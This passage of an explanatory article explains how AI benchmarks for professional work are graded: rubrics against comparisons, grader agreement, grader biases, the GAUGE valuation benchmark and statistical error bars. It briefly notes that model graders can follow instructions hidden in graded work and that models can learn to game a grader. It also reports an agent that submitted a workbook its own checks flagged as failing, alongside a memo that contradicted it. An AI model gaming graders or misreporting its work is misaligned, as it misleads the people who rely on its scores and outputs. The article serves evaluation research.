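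The researchers then estimated how much of the original result came from length, assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. The effect of length is then half of the 26.7-point drop, or 13.3 points. The excellent documents had originally won 70.3% of the time, 20.3 points above chance, so length accounts for about two thirds of their advantage. At equal length, they would have won about 57% of the time, close to the 54.2% for rubrics, although the rubric figure covers all the tasks and not just these pairs.

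Some of this effect may be legitimate. A longer legal memo may be better because it covers more exceptions, and the new versions may have improved as they grew. But the lawyers spent a median of only 1.92 minutes on each pair of legal documents, while GDPval's graders took over an hour. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have saved time by relying on cues such as length.

Oddly, lawyers with four to seven years of practice chose the intended winner in 74.3% of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more did so in 55.7%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the gap may be due to chance. Senior lawyers may also have disagreed with the definition of quality in the prompt.

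One model wrote all the documents, and their six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be precise but incomplete. Yang and colleagues also tested documents with mixed qualities and found a similar advantage for comparisons, with 58% of judgments matching the intended order against 45% for rubrics. However, GPT-5.4, not lawyers, graded those documents.

The study also tested only one set of rubrics. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that dropping criteria on which model graders disagree improved agreement with human labels on JudgmentBench, so better rubrics would probably have narrowed the gap. The study shows that these rubrics separated the three levels poorly, but it is weaker evidence that rubrics in general are worse than comparisons.

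### The case for rubrics

Yang and colleagues do not recommend abandoning rubrics. A law firm can learn from a comparison that one memo beat another, but a rubric can also show that the losing memo missed a filing deadline. The firm can then check whether the deadline mattered and whether the grader marked it correctly.

In *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, Nagl (2026) argues for rubrics mainly because they make grading auditable. Grading is auditable when other people can check the standard, how the grader applied it to each answer, and the final decision. German law, for example, entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, and a court can overturn a grade if the examiner marked a defensible answer wrong. A list of wins and losses contains no reasons that a candidate could challenge. Nagl cites the JudgmentBench result but still recommends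 rubrics as the default where grades must be auditable.

Benchmark makers can also reuse a rubric for every future model, whereas expert comparisons must be repeated for each new one. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, paid three experts per task between $44.10 and $73.50 each to write the reference answer and rubric, or roughly $130 to $220 per task. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of one expert review at $86, so a rubric costs about as much as two or three reviews. These figures come from different projects and are only a rough guide.

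The two methods can also work together. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators wrote rubrics, and a model used them to score responses to open-ended questions. The researchers paired responses whose scores differed clearly, and an annotator checked each pair against the rubric. The rubric makes the preferences easier to explain, but if it leaves out a quality, the preferences will probably miss it too.

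Much of the saving from a rubric depends on having a model do the marking. Otherwise an expert still has to read every response.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Benchmark makers usually test a model grader by measuring how often it agrees with experts. The raw percentage can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 criteria:

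| | Grader B: met | Grader B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: met | 70 | 10 |
| Grader A: not met | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 criteria. But each grader marks 80% of the criteria as met, so they would often agree even if they marked at random. Both would say "met" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "not met" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

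Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If each grader had marked half the criteria as met and they had still agreed on 80% of all the criteria, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60.

In *PRBench*, two experts and several model graders marked the responses of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. The model graders' average kappa with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Scale AI chose o4-mini as the benchmark's grader because it was cheaper than GPT-4.1 and agreed with the experts almost as closely.

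With a kappa of 0.589, two experts who each marked about half the criteria as met would disagree on about one criterion in five. PRBench's 93.9% expert agreement was on whether the criteria were justified, not on whether a response met them. Experts can agree that a memo should explain the main risk and still disagree about whether it does.

Kappa also depends on what the graders have to decide. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), annotators checked whether research reports contained particular pieces of knowledge, and their kappa was 0.841 over 3,695 judgments. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three human raters were unanimous on 99.7% of criteria, so the criteria must have left little room for judgment. The model grader agreed with the raters 96.2% of the time, where chance agreement would be 57.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.911.

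The marking scale also affects the measured agreement between model and expert graders. *RECITE* (2026), which tests models on revising eligibility criteria, compared the same model grader with the same experts on two scales. Kappa was 0.694 on a scale from 0 to 4, using a version that counts near misses as partial agreement. On yes-or-no verdicts it was 0.292, with a standard deviation of 0.286. Kappas from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if their graders used the same scale on similar criteria.

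Patwardhan and colleagues did not use kappa for GDPval because its verdicts include ties. Their automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points below the rate at which experts agreed with one another. If chance agreement were 51%, as in the earlier example, the experts would have achieved about 40% of the possible agreement above chance and the grader about 30%, a wider gap. The researchers still recommend expert grading and do not consider the automated grader a full substitute. The grader also cannot reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, including some that need internet access or programming languages other than Python.

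### Why matching the experts does not make a grader right

Suppose two experts each mark 10% of criteria wrongly, at random. They will agree on 82% of criteria, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Now suppose a model grader is also wrong on 10% of criteria, but always because it accepts invented court cases as real. It too will agree with each expert 82% of the time. The experts' mistakes are spread evenly over the models being tested, but the model grader's mistakes all raise the scores of models that invent cases, so the resulting rankings may be very different despite the identical agreement figures.

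High agreement can also come from an easy comparison. A model grader will usually agree more closely with the average of several people's scores than with one person's, because the average is less noisy. Nagl gives the example of a study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays. The reliability was 0.96 for the average of their grades but only 0.58 for a single professor's.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found that model graders' scores correlated more strongly with the average of several people's scores than with one person's. Five models and three people scored answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. For answer quality, which graders could check against the task's requirements, the correlation between two people was 0.474. A model's correlation was 0.418 with one person and 0.519 with the average of all three. A researcher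 who compared 0.519 with 0.474 would wrongly conclude that the models had outperformed the people, because only the first figure uses averaged scores.

*SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, has the same problem. Its human graders disagreed substantially with one another, but the model grader's scores had a rank correlation of 0.718 with the average of their scores. This is good evidence that the model's scores track the experts' average, but it doesn't show that they would match a single expert's.

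Another weakness of correlation is that it measures whether two graders put work in the same order, not whether they give it the same marks. A grader that scored everything 20 points higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them but pass work that they would fail. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical research, found correlations between model graders and experts from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69, and recommends interpreting correlation separately from agreement.

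A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five participants compared each of ten pairs of research reports. The model grader agreed with an individual participant 68% of the time, while two participants agreed 58% of the time. This can happen when a model usually makes the same choice as the majority. With only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's agreement rate ran from 54% to 80%.

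### Known biases of model graders

Model graders tend to prefer their own output, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that links this to a general preference for familiar-sounding text. GDPval's grader agreed less with experts when it assessed the work of strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to the same bias. The bias isn't always large enough to change a ranking. In ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself last among the 14 models it graded.

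The order in which a grader sees two pieces of work can also affect its choice. Researchers can reduce this bias by randomising the order or by having the grader score each piece separately. The GDPval-AA grader is instructed not to favour either position or guess a model's identity from its style, but this may not eliminate the bias.

Length and layout matter too. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the JudgmentBench preferences from surface features such as word count, headings and reading difficulty. These features predicted GPT-5.4-mini's choices best (0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), followed by the lawyers' (0.67) and GPT-5.4's (0.57).

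Yang and colleagues also had eight models grade the JudgmentBench documents. In comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended winner 89.0% of the time, while the lawyers did so 66.9% of the time. A closely related model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote all the documents, and Claude Opus 4.8 may be good at recognising length or the style of a Claude model told to be excellent. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it judges legal work better than a lawyer.

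When GPT-5.4 marked the documents with the rubrics, it made a different error and tended to reverse the intended order, with an average rank correlation of −0.250. Better documents earned more points but also lost more, with average deductions of 1.9 points for intermediate documents and 3.0 for excellent ones. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent above intermediate in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing the deductions hardly changed the lawyers' results, so the problem was mostly in how the model applied them.

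Nagl adds two risks that matter more when someone has a reason to raise a score. Model graders may follow instructions hidden in the work they are grading, and a model trained against a grader can learn to produce what that grader scores highly. Either could raise a benchmark score without improving the work.

### How far to trust model graders

Experts often test a model grader on answers written by people, but benchmarks use it to grade answers written by models. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested whether a model could replace a randomly chosen human reviewer, with 0.5 as the passing score. With one expert's grades as the reference, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on answers by people and 0.00 on answers by models. Its marks for reaching the correct legal result also correlated less closely with human marks on models' answers (0.62) than on people's answers (0.76).

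Some benchmark makers average the scores of several model graders, as Vals AI does for Harvey's legal benchmark. This reduces random mistakes but not the ones the graders share. Mukherjee and colleagues found that on more subjective qualities, such as whether the language was acceptable, two models' scores correlated about as closely as two people's did (0.356 and 0.357), but a model's scores correlated less with a person's (0.207). Averaging the models' scores moved the result closer to the models' consensus, not the people's. On the question with a checkable answer, the models reached 88% of the human level of agreement.

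These were everyday questions, so the figures may not apply to professional work, but other evidence points the same way. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clarifying rubrics without using human marks made model graders agree more with one another but not with people. On GDPval tasks, the three model graders in *Joules-to-GDP* gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. When experts reviewed 32 of the main grader's decisions without seeing its verdicts, they agreed with 23 of them, or 72%. With so few decisions, the true rate could be between about 55% and 84%.

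Model graders are therefore best used on criteria with checkable answers, where a few expert marks on the same work can show whether they are reliable. Benchmark makers can also give the grader examples of expert marking. In *Xpertbench*, experts mark one GPT-5 response to a task and explain every decision, and the grader sees this example before it marks other models' responses. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' 52 percentage points more often than they disagreed, which means 76% agreement and 24% disagreement if every verdict counted as one or the other. The method did better than the same kind of grading without an example, but it took so much expert time that the researchers used it on only 245 of their 1,346 tasks.

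## Scoring work on which competent professionals disagree

Experts can agree on how to mark a piece of work and still reach different answers when they do the work themselves. A benchmark that scores a model by how close it comes to one expert's answer can therefore mark it down for a choice that another expert would have made. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, researchers mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the AI company StepFun measured this problem in company valuation, then built GAUGE, a benchmark that tries to allow for it.

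### Grading analysts against one another

A valuation model is usually a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's cash flows and converts them into an estimated value per share. It discounts future cash flows at the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), which is the average yearly return that shareholders and lenders require, weighted by their shares of the company's funding.

Small differences in this rate can change a company's valuation substantially. Suppose a company will generate $100 million next year and that amount will grow by 2.5% a year forever. Its value is $100 million divided by the difference between the WACC and the growth rate. The company is worth $1.57 billion at a WACC of 8.85% and $1.28 billion, or 19% less, at 10.32%. The gap between those rates, 1.47 percentage points, is the median difference the researchers found between professional analysts valuing the same company.

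One study used 137 professional workbooks on 65 companies, two or three per company, built independently. It treated one analyst's workbook as the answer key and graded another's against it, comparing up to nine quantities. A revenue forecast passed if it was within 5% of the key, a share price if it was within 10%, and a weighted average cost of capital (WACC) if it was within half a percentage point. The score was the share of quantities that passed.

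The median score across 108 gradings was 0.33, and 92.6% of them fell below 0.70. With tolerances four times the standard width, wide enough to pass a share price 40% away from the answer key, the median rose to 0.80, but a third of the gradings were still below 0.70.

| Quantity | What it is | Within tolerance | Within three times the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | Return on safe government debt | 66% | 90% |
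| Next year's revenue | Forecast sales | 47% | 60% |
| Equity risk premium | Extra return investors want for holding shares | 42% | 81% |
| Tax rate | Share of profit paid in tax | 32% | 66% |
| Beta | How strongly the share moves with the market | 27% | 67% |
| Terminal growth | Growth assumed after the forecast ends | 27% | 47% |
| Share price | The model's final estimate | 24% | 53% |
| WACC | The discount rate | 13% | 56% |

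Analysts agreed most on the risk-free rate, which they can look up, and least on WACC, which combines several other estimates. The ranking depends partly on the tolerances, though. When the researchers tripled them, WACC passed more often than share price or terminal growth.

The 108 gradings also overstate the amount of evidence, because each pair of workbooks can count twice, once with each analyst's workbook as the answer key. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in date, purpose or quality, though date alone does not explain the disagreement, since the median was still 0.33 among models built from the same year's accounts. The audit also can't show which analyst was right. A full benchmark rubric would include criteria that most analysts pass, such as whether the balance sheet balances.

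A model that scores 0.33 against an answer key based on expert opinion may be as good as a professional or much worse. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when experts disagree enough, an expert may score no better on such a test than someone answering at random. Suppose doctors split evenly between two diagnoses on every case, and the test's makers use one doctor's choices as the key. A second doctor will match the key about half the time, the same rate as random guessing.

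### How GAUGE marks a valuation

GAUGE draws on 1,001 workbooks covering 922 companies. Analysts built the workbooks for commercial work, and the researchers licensed them from a data provider. Each of its 196 tasks gives the agent three years of a company's accounts. The agent must produce a workbook with five years of forecasts, a short investment memo, and a file listing the source of each key assumption. It has no internet access and can't see other analysts' forecasts.

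The 56 criteria cover reading the inputs, building the model, forecasting, valuation and communication. Each one earns a fail, a pass or, in some cases, "excellent". GAUGE marks them in three ways:

- Code marks 29 criteria that have one right answer, such as whether past revenue matches the accounts and whether the forecasts are live formulas.
- Numerical rules mark four criteria that depend on judgment, such as whether the WACC falls within a range that professionals use.
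- A model grader, Claude Opus 4.8, marks 23 criteria on quality, such as whether the memo connects its risks to the assumptions that drive the valuation.

GAUGE combines two ranges to score a WACC. Suppose the middle 80% of workbooks in an industry use a WACC between 7% and 12%, and the analyst whose workbook supplied the task used 7.26%. GAUGE extends the analyst's figure by 3.74 points each way, to between 3.52% and 11%, because 90% of the differences the audit found within the same company were no larger than that. It rates any WACC in the overlap, between 7% and 11%, as "excellent". It then adds half the overlap's width on each side, so a WACC between 5% and 13% still passes.

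Two of the other three rules instead compare the agent's answer with a single analyst's. One gives full marks if the company's implied price relative to its earnings is within 20% of the figure in an analyst's workbook, and the other compares the forecast profit margin with an analyst's hidden forecast. The third rule only checks that the agent gave the company's divisions different margins. Two analysts' share prices for the same company differed by a median of 25%, so many professionals would not get full marks under the 20% rule. GAUGE therefore keeps part of the single-reference problem it was meant to solve.

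The model grader marks each criterion five times and uses the most common mark, to reduce random variation. It matched the consensus of three experts on 86.7% of 460 cases, and on 82.9% of those about valuation. The researchers also tried GPT-5.6-sol as the grader on a sample of workbooks. It gave consistently lower marks but still ranked Claude Fable 5 first, ahead of GPT-5.6-sol.

A fail is worth 0 points, a pass 60 and an excellent 100. GAUGE averages the criteria within each group, then the groups within each of the five areas, then the areas. Criteria that don't apply drop out, such as the WACC criteria for a bank, whose analysts use a different method. The final score is:

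score = the lower of (the average) and (the lowest cap triggered)

If an agent triggers no cap, its score is the average.

### Errors that cap the score

The caps come from eight gates, which code checks for errors that make a workbook unusable:

| Error | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Forecast uses information from after the valuation date | 35 |
| Balance sheet does not balance | 40 |
| Cash flow does not match the change in cash | 45 |
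| Forecasts are typed-in numbers instead of formulas | 50 |
| A cited source does not exist | 50 |
| Divisions do not add up to the whole company | 55 |
| Unresolved circular formula | 60 |
| Faulty step from company value to share value | 60 |

DeepSeek v4-flash's valuation of Verizon shows why an average score is not enough. The workbook passed 24 of the 25 criteria that GAUGE scored and averaged 69.6. It failed the criterion for the balance sheet, where total assets differed from liabilities plus equity by more than 21% in all five forecast years, and the gap grew from $83 billion to $96 billion. The workbook's own checks page displayed "FAIL" five times, but the agent submitted it anyway. The agent's memo also valued Verizon at about $35 to $42 per share, while the workbook gave $108.57. The balance-sheet gate reduced the score from 69.6 to 40.

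A gate's usefulness depends on how accurately it detects faults. An early version of the citation gate caught 77% of workbooks because it required every number in the memo to appear in the assumptions file, so the researchers narrowed it. They had also planned that 12 professional research models should never trigger a gate, but some did, for reasons such as broken links to data terminals and statements combined on one page. They kept the gates and tested them on workbooks in the required format instead, so a gate can penalise a professional's usual layout.

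### Analysts, students and agents on one scale

To check that GAUGE measures skill, the researchers had 55 people each complete three tasks. The instructions and scoring were the same as for the agents, but the agents had 30 minutes, while people had no time limit and took a median of 200 to 273 minutes per attempt, depending on the group.

| | Score | Construction criteria passed | Judgment criteria passed | Attempts that triggered a gate |
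|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 senior analysts | 88.3 | 92.5% | 88.9% | 17% |
| 18 junior analysts | 66.0 | 85.8% | 59.1% | 55% |
| 25 finance students | 43.2 | 65.7% | 45.2% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5 (best agent) | 53.4 | 93% | 78% | 10% |

The lowest senior score was 83.8 and the highest junior score was 76.6, so the groups did not overlap. This is good evidence that GAUGE rewards experience, but the participants came from the same provider network as the workbooks, so senior analysts may have done well partly because they share the network's conventions.

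The scores are harder to accept because they don't fit the published formula, under which code checks can earn at most 60 points. An ordinary company's workbook with the best possible mark on every criterion would average about 70 for reading the inputs, 69 for construction, 97 for forecasting, 85 for valuation and 73 for communication. Its total would be about 79, but the seniors averaged 88.3. The researchers may have scored people on a different scale, or the formula may be wrong.

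By score, Claude Fable 5 was behind all 12 seniors and 15 of the 18 juniors. But it passed more criteria of both kinds than the average junior and triggered far fewer gates. Juniors could have earned more "excellent" marks, which pass rates don't show. Until the researchers explain the scale, pass rates are a safer basis for comparison, and they place the best agent between the juniors and the seniors on judgment.

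All 24 agents tested in July 2026 passed a larger share of construction criteria than of judgment criteria, with a median gap of 26 points. The gap was 26.7 points for juniors and 3.6 for seniors. The gap on real matters of judgment may be wider, because 10 of the 33 "judgment" criteria are code checks, such as whether the agent copied past revenue correctly.

The researchers also turned off extended reasoning in every model where they could. They could not turn it off in Claude Fable 5, which ran with its default reasoning. This may have given it an advantage and makes its lead hard to interpret.

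Agents defined free cash flow correctly in 98% of cases, but they separated the spending needed to maintain a business from the spending needed to expand it in only 2%. In the Emerson task, Claude Fable 5 tested how its valuation would change with different WACCs and long-term growth rates, the example given in the prompt. The model grader failed it on the criterion for this analysis in all five votes, because the value of an industrial manufacturer depends on sales volumes, prices and margins, and the agent had varied none of them.

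Agents also used round numbers more often, with 40% of their WACC estimates being multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in a sample of professional workbooks. Even so, their rankings of companies by WACC agreed with an analyst's about as closely as two analysts' rankings agreed with each other.

### What a professional range can get wrong

A range has to include reasonable values and exclude unreasonable ones. The researchers built industry ranges for six assumptions without using the company under test, and the ranges contained 80.8% of real analysts' values. Then the researchers moved each value up and down by twice the typical disagreement between analysts, and the ranges excluded 66.1% of the altered values. For WACC, where the shift was 2.94 percentage points, the ranges excluded only 57.9%. In the earlier example, adding 2.94 points to the WACC would cut the company's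 value by nearly a third. Some altered values are reasonable, since a shift can bring an unusually high WACC closer to normal, but the test suggests the WACC ranges are generous.

A range can also include values that are common but wrong. *Errors and Questionable Judgments in Analysts' DCF Models* (2016) examined 120 valuation models in reports from US brokers. The median model had three errors of theory or execution and four questionable economic judgments. Correcting a major error changed the average valuation by between −2% and 14%. Interviews showed that analysts made real mistakes, but also knew that nobody paid them for a textbook-perfect valuation. If many analysts make the same mistake, a range built from their valuations will accept it and may reject a correct valuation.

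This also means that an agent can earn marks by learning what is typical. When the researchers gave agents a table of typical industry assumptions, with no figures from the company itself, their valuation scores rose by 4.0 points. Training a model on 146 successful attempts raised its valuation score by 8.4 points but lowered its score for assumptions by 4.9, and its overall score did not improve. GAUGE's numerical rules score only the figure, so an unusual WACC gets the same score with a good reason as with none.

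GAUGE's ranking depends mostly on its model grader, and the professional ranges have little effect on it. In the median workbook, only one of the four numerical rules applied. Removing all four hardly changed the order of the agents (a rank correlation of 0.965), while removing the criteria marked by the model grader changed it much more (0.683).

### How medical exams use disagreement

Medical educators have long had a more direct way to score questions on which experts disagree. In a script concordance test, the examinee reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment. The examinee then gets a new piece of information and rates its effect on a five-point scale, from −2 (much less likely or appropriate) to +2 (much more). A panel of experienced doctors takes the test first, and their answers become the answer key.

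According to the guidelines in *Script Concordance Tests*, the credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. In an example from *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*, six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. An examinee gets 1 point for +1, 0.5 for +2, about 0.17 for 0, and nothing for a negative answer. That study also dropped 18 questions that its panel of 26 urologists considered confusing or irrelevant, so that a badly written question would not be mistaken for a real difference of opinion.

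*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* applied the same method to language models, comparing four of them with medical students, residents and attending physicians on 750 questions from ten sources. GPT-4o scored highest of the models, at 63.6%. The models matched or beat students on several tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Those models are now old, but *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, still uses the questions.

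Panel scoring has a serious flaw in that it can reward people for avoiding extreme answers. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, reanalysed test results and found that examinees could raise their scores a great deal by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who chose 0 for every question would have beaten most examinees who used the scale as intended, probably because experts who disagree often spread their answers around the middle, so 0 earns partial credit on many questions. Lineberry and colleagues advise against this kind of scoring. An agent that gives every company a typical WACC is using much the same strategy. A benchmark maker can check whether the scoring rewards it by calculating the score of an imaginary agent that always gives the middle answer.

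Another approach is to check whether a model disagrees with experts more than they disagree with one another. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) found that doctors often differed more among themselves than AI models differed from the doctors' consensus. Its proposed measures compare a model's diagnoses with the range of expert opinions, so the result does not depend on which doctor wrote the answer key. These measures still can't show that a diagnosis is correct when the doctors share a mistake.

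### Fields without a thousand workbooks

Few professions have a large collection of comparable work that a benchmark maker can license. Even GAUGE had only 17 pairs of workbooks to estimate how much analysts' share prices differ. *FinProBench* instead uses 1,723 public documents from 57 financial occupations, with at least 20 per occupation. A language model identified the qualities they have in common, and a quality becomes a standard for the occupation if it appears in at least 60% of the documents. This is much cheaper, but graders learn only what a report usually contains, not which conclusions are reasonable. The standards also leave out good practices that most people have not adopted.

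Another option is to mark the reasoning and accept any conclusion that the evidence supports. *FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for 120 financial tasks, such as deciding whether to recommend a loan. Its rubrics also penalise invented data, firm claims based on too little information, and promises about investment returns. The benchmark took about 1,200 person-hours to build, or ten per task, even though each rubric covers six cases of the same kind.

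A model grader's scores differed from a financial expert's by an average of 1.6 points out of 100. But both used the same rubric, so this does not show that two experts would agree on which conclusions the evidence supports. Benchmark makers could test this by having a second expert complete some of the tasks independently, as the GAUGE audit did with existing workbooks. If the two experts give the same answer, a single reference answer is probably safe. If not, the makers can ask each to defend their answer before deciding whether to accept both.

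## How many tasks and repeats a score needs

Even when experts agree on how to grade, a benchmark score depends partly on chance. The makers could have chosen other tasks, the model could have answered the same tasks differently, and the grader could have marked the same answers differently.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value. For tasks marked pass or fail:

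standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error of a pass rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the share of tasks the model passes and *n* is the number of tasks. A model that passes 60 of 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 50% to 70%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many tasks.

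Few benchmark makers draw their tasks at random, and the interval doesn't allow for a bias in how they chose them.

### A two-point gap on a leaderboard

APEX-Agents tests agents on investment banking, consulting and corporate law. It has 240 tasks, each attempted three times, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*. The score is the average share of attempts that meet every criterion. In autumn 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% ± 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% ± 4.9.

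The margins on the leaderboard in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) are 95% confidence intervals, calculated by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new set of tasks at random from the benchmark, sometimes drawing the same task more than once, and recalculates the average score. It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval.

The formula supports reading ±4.7 as a 95% interval. With 240 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 75.5% has a standard error of 2.8 points, so ±4.7 is too large to be a standard error. The 95% interval would be ±5.4 points, and averaging three attempts removes some of the model's own variation, which makes ±4.7 about right.

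To compare the two models, one needs the standard error of the gap between them. If the scores came from separate sets of tasks, it would be:

standard error of the gap = √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²)

Dividing the published margins by 1.96 gives standard errors of 2.4 and 2.5, which the formula combines into 3.5. The gap is therefore 2 ± 6.8 points. The results are compatible with anything from Opus being almost 5 points better to Sonnet being almost 9 points better.

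The common shortcut of checking whether two intervals overlap is too strict a test of whether two scores differ. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* page lists a later entry, Gemini 4 Argon, at 82.4% ± 4.3. Its interval overlaps with Sonnet's, but the difference between the two scores is 6.9 ± 6.4 percentage points, a range that excludes zero.

### Comparing task by task

Both Claude models attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the draw happened to include many hard tasks, both scores fell, and the gap changed much less. A paired comparison uses this by calculating the difference on each task first. Miller gives the standard error as:

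standard error of the gap = √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2 × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub> × *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks. If *r* were 0.5, the interval on the gap would shrink from ±6.8 to ±4.8. This is a reasonable assumption because *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that on many benchmarks a paired gap has about the same variance as one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5.

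Pairing can't remove the luck in each model's attempts. The difference between ±5.4 for one attempt and the published ±4.7 suggests that this luck causes between a third and two fifths of the variance in a single-attempt score. Even if exactly the same tasks were easy and hard for both models, three attempts per task would leave an interval of about ±2.7 on the gap, so the 2-point lead would still be too small to show which model is better.

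When each model tries each task once, McNemar's test makes the paired comparison by counting the tasks that only one model passes. Suppose two models each try 240 tasks. Both pass 161 and both fail 44, while only the first passes 20 and only the second passes 15. The 205 tasks with matching results don't show which model is better, so the test uses only the other 35. A fair coin tossed 35 times would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 15 about half the time.

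Vidgen and colleagues used this test on their first results, from 480 tasks. There was no significant difference between Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 24.0%, and GPT-5.2, which scored 23.0%. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 18.4%, was significant, although their intervals overlap.

Leaderboards seldom publish paired results, partly because each covers only two models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of those pairs would appear to differ even if all ten models were equally good. Benchek, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) therefore used a stricter threshold in *The AI Productivity Index*, which describes an earlier Mercor benchmark, and still found significant differences between the models in 35 of 45 pairs on 400 tasks.

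### When the same model gives different results

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, shows how much an agent's score can vary between runs of the same task. On an expense reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

These swings partly cancel out over a whole benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified from three models, each with two sets of agent software. A single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be luck. Halving the size of a gain quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports Bjarnason and colleagues' calculations that a 2-point gain takes about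 9 runs to detect and a 1-point gain about 36.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, doesn't eliminate the variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Miller advises against lowering it because that can widen the differences in score between questions. If a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time at the normal setting and another 40% of the time, at temperature 0 it might always get the first right and the second wrong. The score on each question would stop varying, but the result may no longer describe the model that people use.

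Repeats also show how consistent a model is. In Vidgen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of attempts on average, which is the pass rate a bank can expect if it runs each task once. Over eight attempts at each task, the model passed 40.0% of tasks at least once but only 11.0% all eight times.

Repeating tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. By the same rough calculation as before, unlimited attempts would narrow Sonnet's interval on APEX-Agents only from ±4.7 to ±4.3, while twice as many tasks would narrow it to ±3.3. Repeats are more useful for comparing two models, because testing both on the same tasks already removes much of the variation between tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that the models' own variation was typically the larger part of the variation that remained.

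### Noise from the grader

A model grader can mark the same answer differently if it grades it twice. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three answers per question from each model and had the same panel of graders mark each answer three times. Variation between a model's answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times as large as variation between gradings of one answer. With a fixed panel, money for repeats is therefore better spent on collecting new answers than on regrading the same ones.

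A grader can also be consistently strict or lenient, and repeating the grading doesn't reveal this. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that such differences between graders were the largest source of variance in scores on a general benchmark and a clinical one. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences related to the grader made up 73% of the variance on a safety benchmark.

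A grader may favour certain kinds of answer, so differences between graders can change the ranking as well as the scores. *CyclicJudge* proposes rotating several graders across the answers, so that their differences average out while each answer is graded only once.

### Why 1,980 comparisons are not 1,980 results

All the formulas so far assume independent results, but GDPval's results are not independent. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine expert verdicts per model on each of 220 tasks, and all nine compare the model's work with the same professional's work. If that professional did the task poorly, the model may win all nine comparisons.

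The design effect estimates how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. If ρ were 0.5, for illustration, the design effect would be 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, and the 1,980 comparisons would be as informative as 396 independent ones. The table applies other illustrative values of ρ to Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6%.

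| ρ (illustrative) | Design effect | Equivalent independent results | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,980 | ±2.2 points |
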